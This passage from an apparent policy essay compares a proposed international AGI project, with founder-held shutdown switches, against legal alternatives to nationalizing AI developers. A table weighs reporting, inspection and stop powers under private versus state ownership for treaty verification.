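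The design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is the closest of these to the 1946 plan. The United States would found the project with eight other countries and hold 52 percent of the votes. The project would hire private companies to develop the models, and its members would ban frontier training anywhere else. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founding member would have a switch that could shut the data centres down.

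The switches go further than verification because a member that suspected cheating could act at once. But they would protect only the founders from each other, and China would not be a founder. China could join later or receive some benefits if it stopped training frontier models. It might object much as the Soviet Union did in 1946, because the United States would keep its lead and a majority of the votes.

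### What ownership adds to legal power

Under a treaty, a government must be able to make its AI developers report, admit inspectors and stop when told to. It can get these powers by law, without owning the developers.

| What the treaty needs | With private companies | What state ownership would change |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on chips and training runs | A reporting law with penalties | The government would hold the records itself, and could also classify them |
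| Access for inspectors | The company's consent or a warrant | No warrant, but more state secrets on the site |
| A way to stop a banned run | A licence that the government can withdraw, perhaps after a court case | An immediate order |
| Protection against a company that cheats | Inspectors, rivals and employees | Fewer companies to watch, and fewer rivals to report them |
| Protection against a government that cheats | Foreign inspectors and intelligence, and perhaps companies that object | Less independence for the companies |

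The clearest gain is speed. If a treaty set a limit that a large data centre could break in a few hours, an immediate order to stop would be much more useful than a licence that takes months to withdraw. But governments can act quickly against private companies too, as the US government did over Fable 5. A law could settle in advance who can give such an order, and let a court review it afterwards.

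Nationalization would also need the legislature's support. Belfield estimates that buying the leading American companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and expects strong opposition in Congress and the courts if the government seized them instead. The Defense Production Act may not authorize a takeover without the approval of Congress and the courts. A Congress willing to take over the industry could pass an inspection law at a tiny fraction of the cost.
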